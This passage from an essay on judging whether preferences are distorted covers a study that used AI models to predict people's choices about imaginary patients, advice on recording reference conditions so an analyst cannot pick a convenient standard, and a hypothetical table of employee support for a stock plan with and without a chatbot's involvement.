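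The clearest sign of change came from AI models trained to predict each person's choices. In three of the four sessions tested, prediction errors for people with unsteady answers and shifting models increased with the number of questions since training. Constant noise would cause errors, but it wouldn't make a model's predictions worse over time. Overall, one type of individually trained model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for these people than for those who were steady on both measures. The study lasted at most about two weeks, and its participants were members of the public answering questions about imaginary patients, so it is weak evidence about moral change over years or among doctors.

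### What to record

An analyst who reports that a preference is distorted should record the reference condition, the reason for choosing it and whether the conclusion holds under a different one. The analyst should write down the condition and the reason before seeing the results, to avoid picking whichever standard gives a convenient answer. Bernheim and Rangel recommend a similar check, in which anyone who doubts that an excluded choice is suspect can see how the results change when it is included.

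Suppose Dana's employer obtains these results:

| Reference condition | Share favouring the stock plan |
|---|---|
| Current judgement, with the chatbot | 70% |
| Judgement without the chatbot | 58% |
| Judgement without the chatbot, after learning how often single companies fail | 46% |
| The same, after a week of reflection | 44% |
| Endorsement a year later, with the chatbot | 72% |

The employer could choose the third condition because most employees want a secure old age, the failure rate bears directly on that goal, and an outside body with no stock to sell supplied the figures. It should then report that a majority prefers the fund or has no preference, and that this conclusion reverses under three of the other four conditions. At least four in ten employees favour the stock plan under all five conditions. That may justify keeping the plan available, but it doesn't justify making it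 the default. However, if something at the company has influenced every employee in the same way, it could have raised all five figures.
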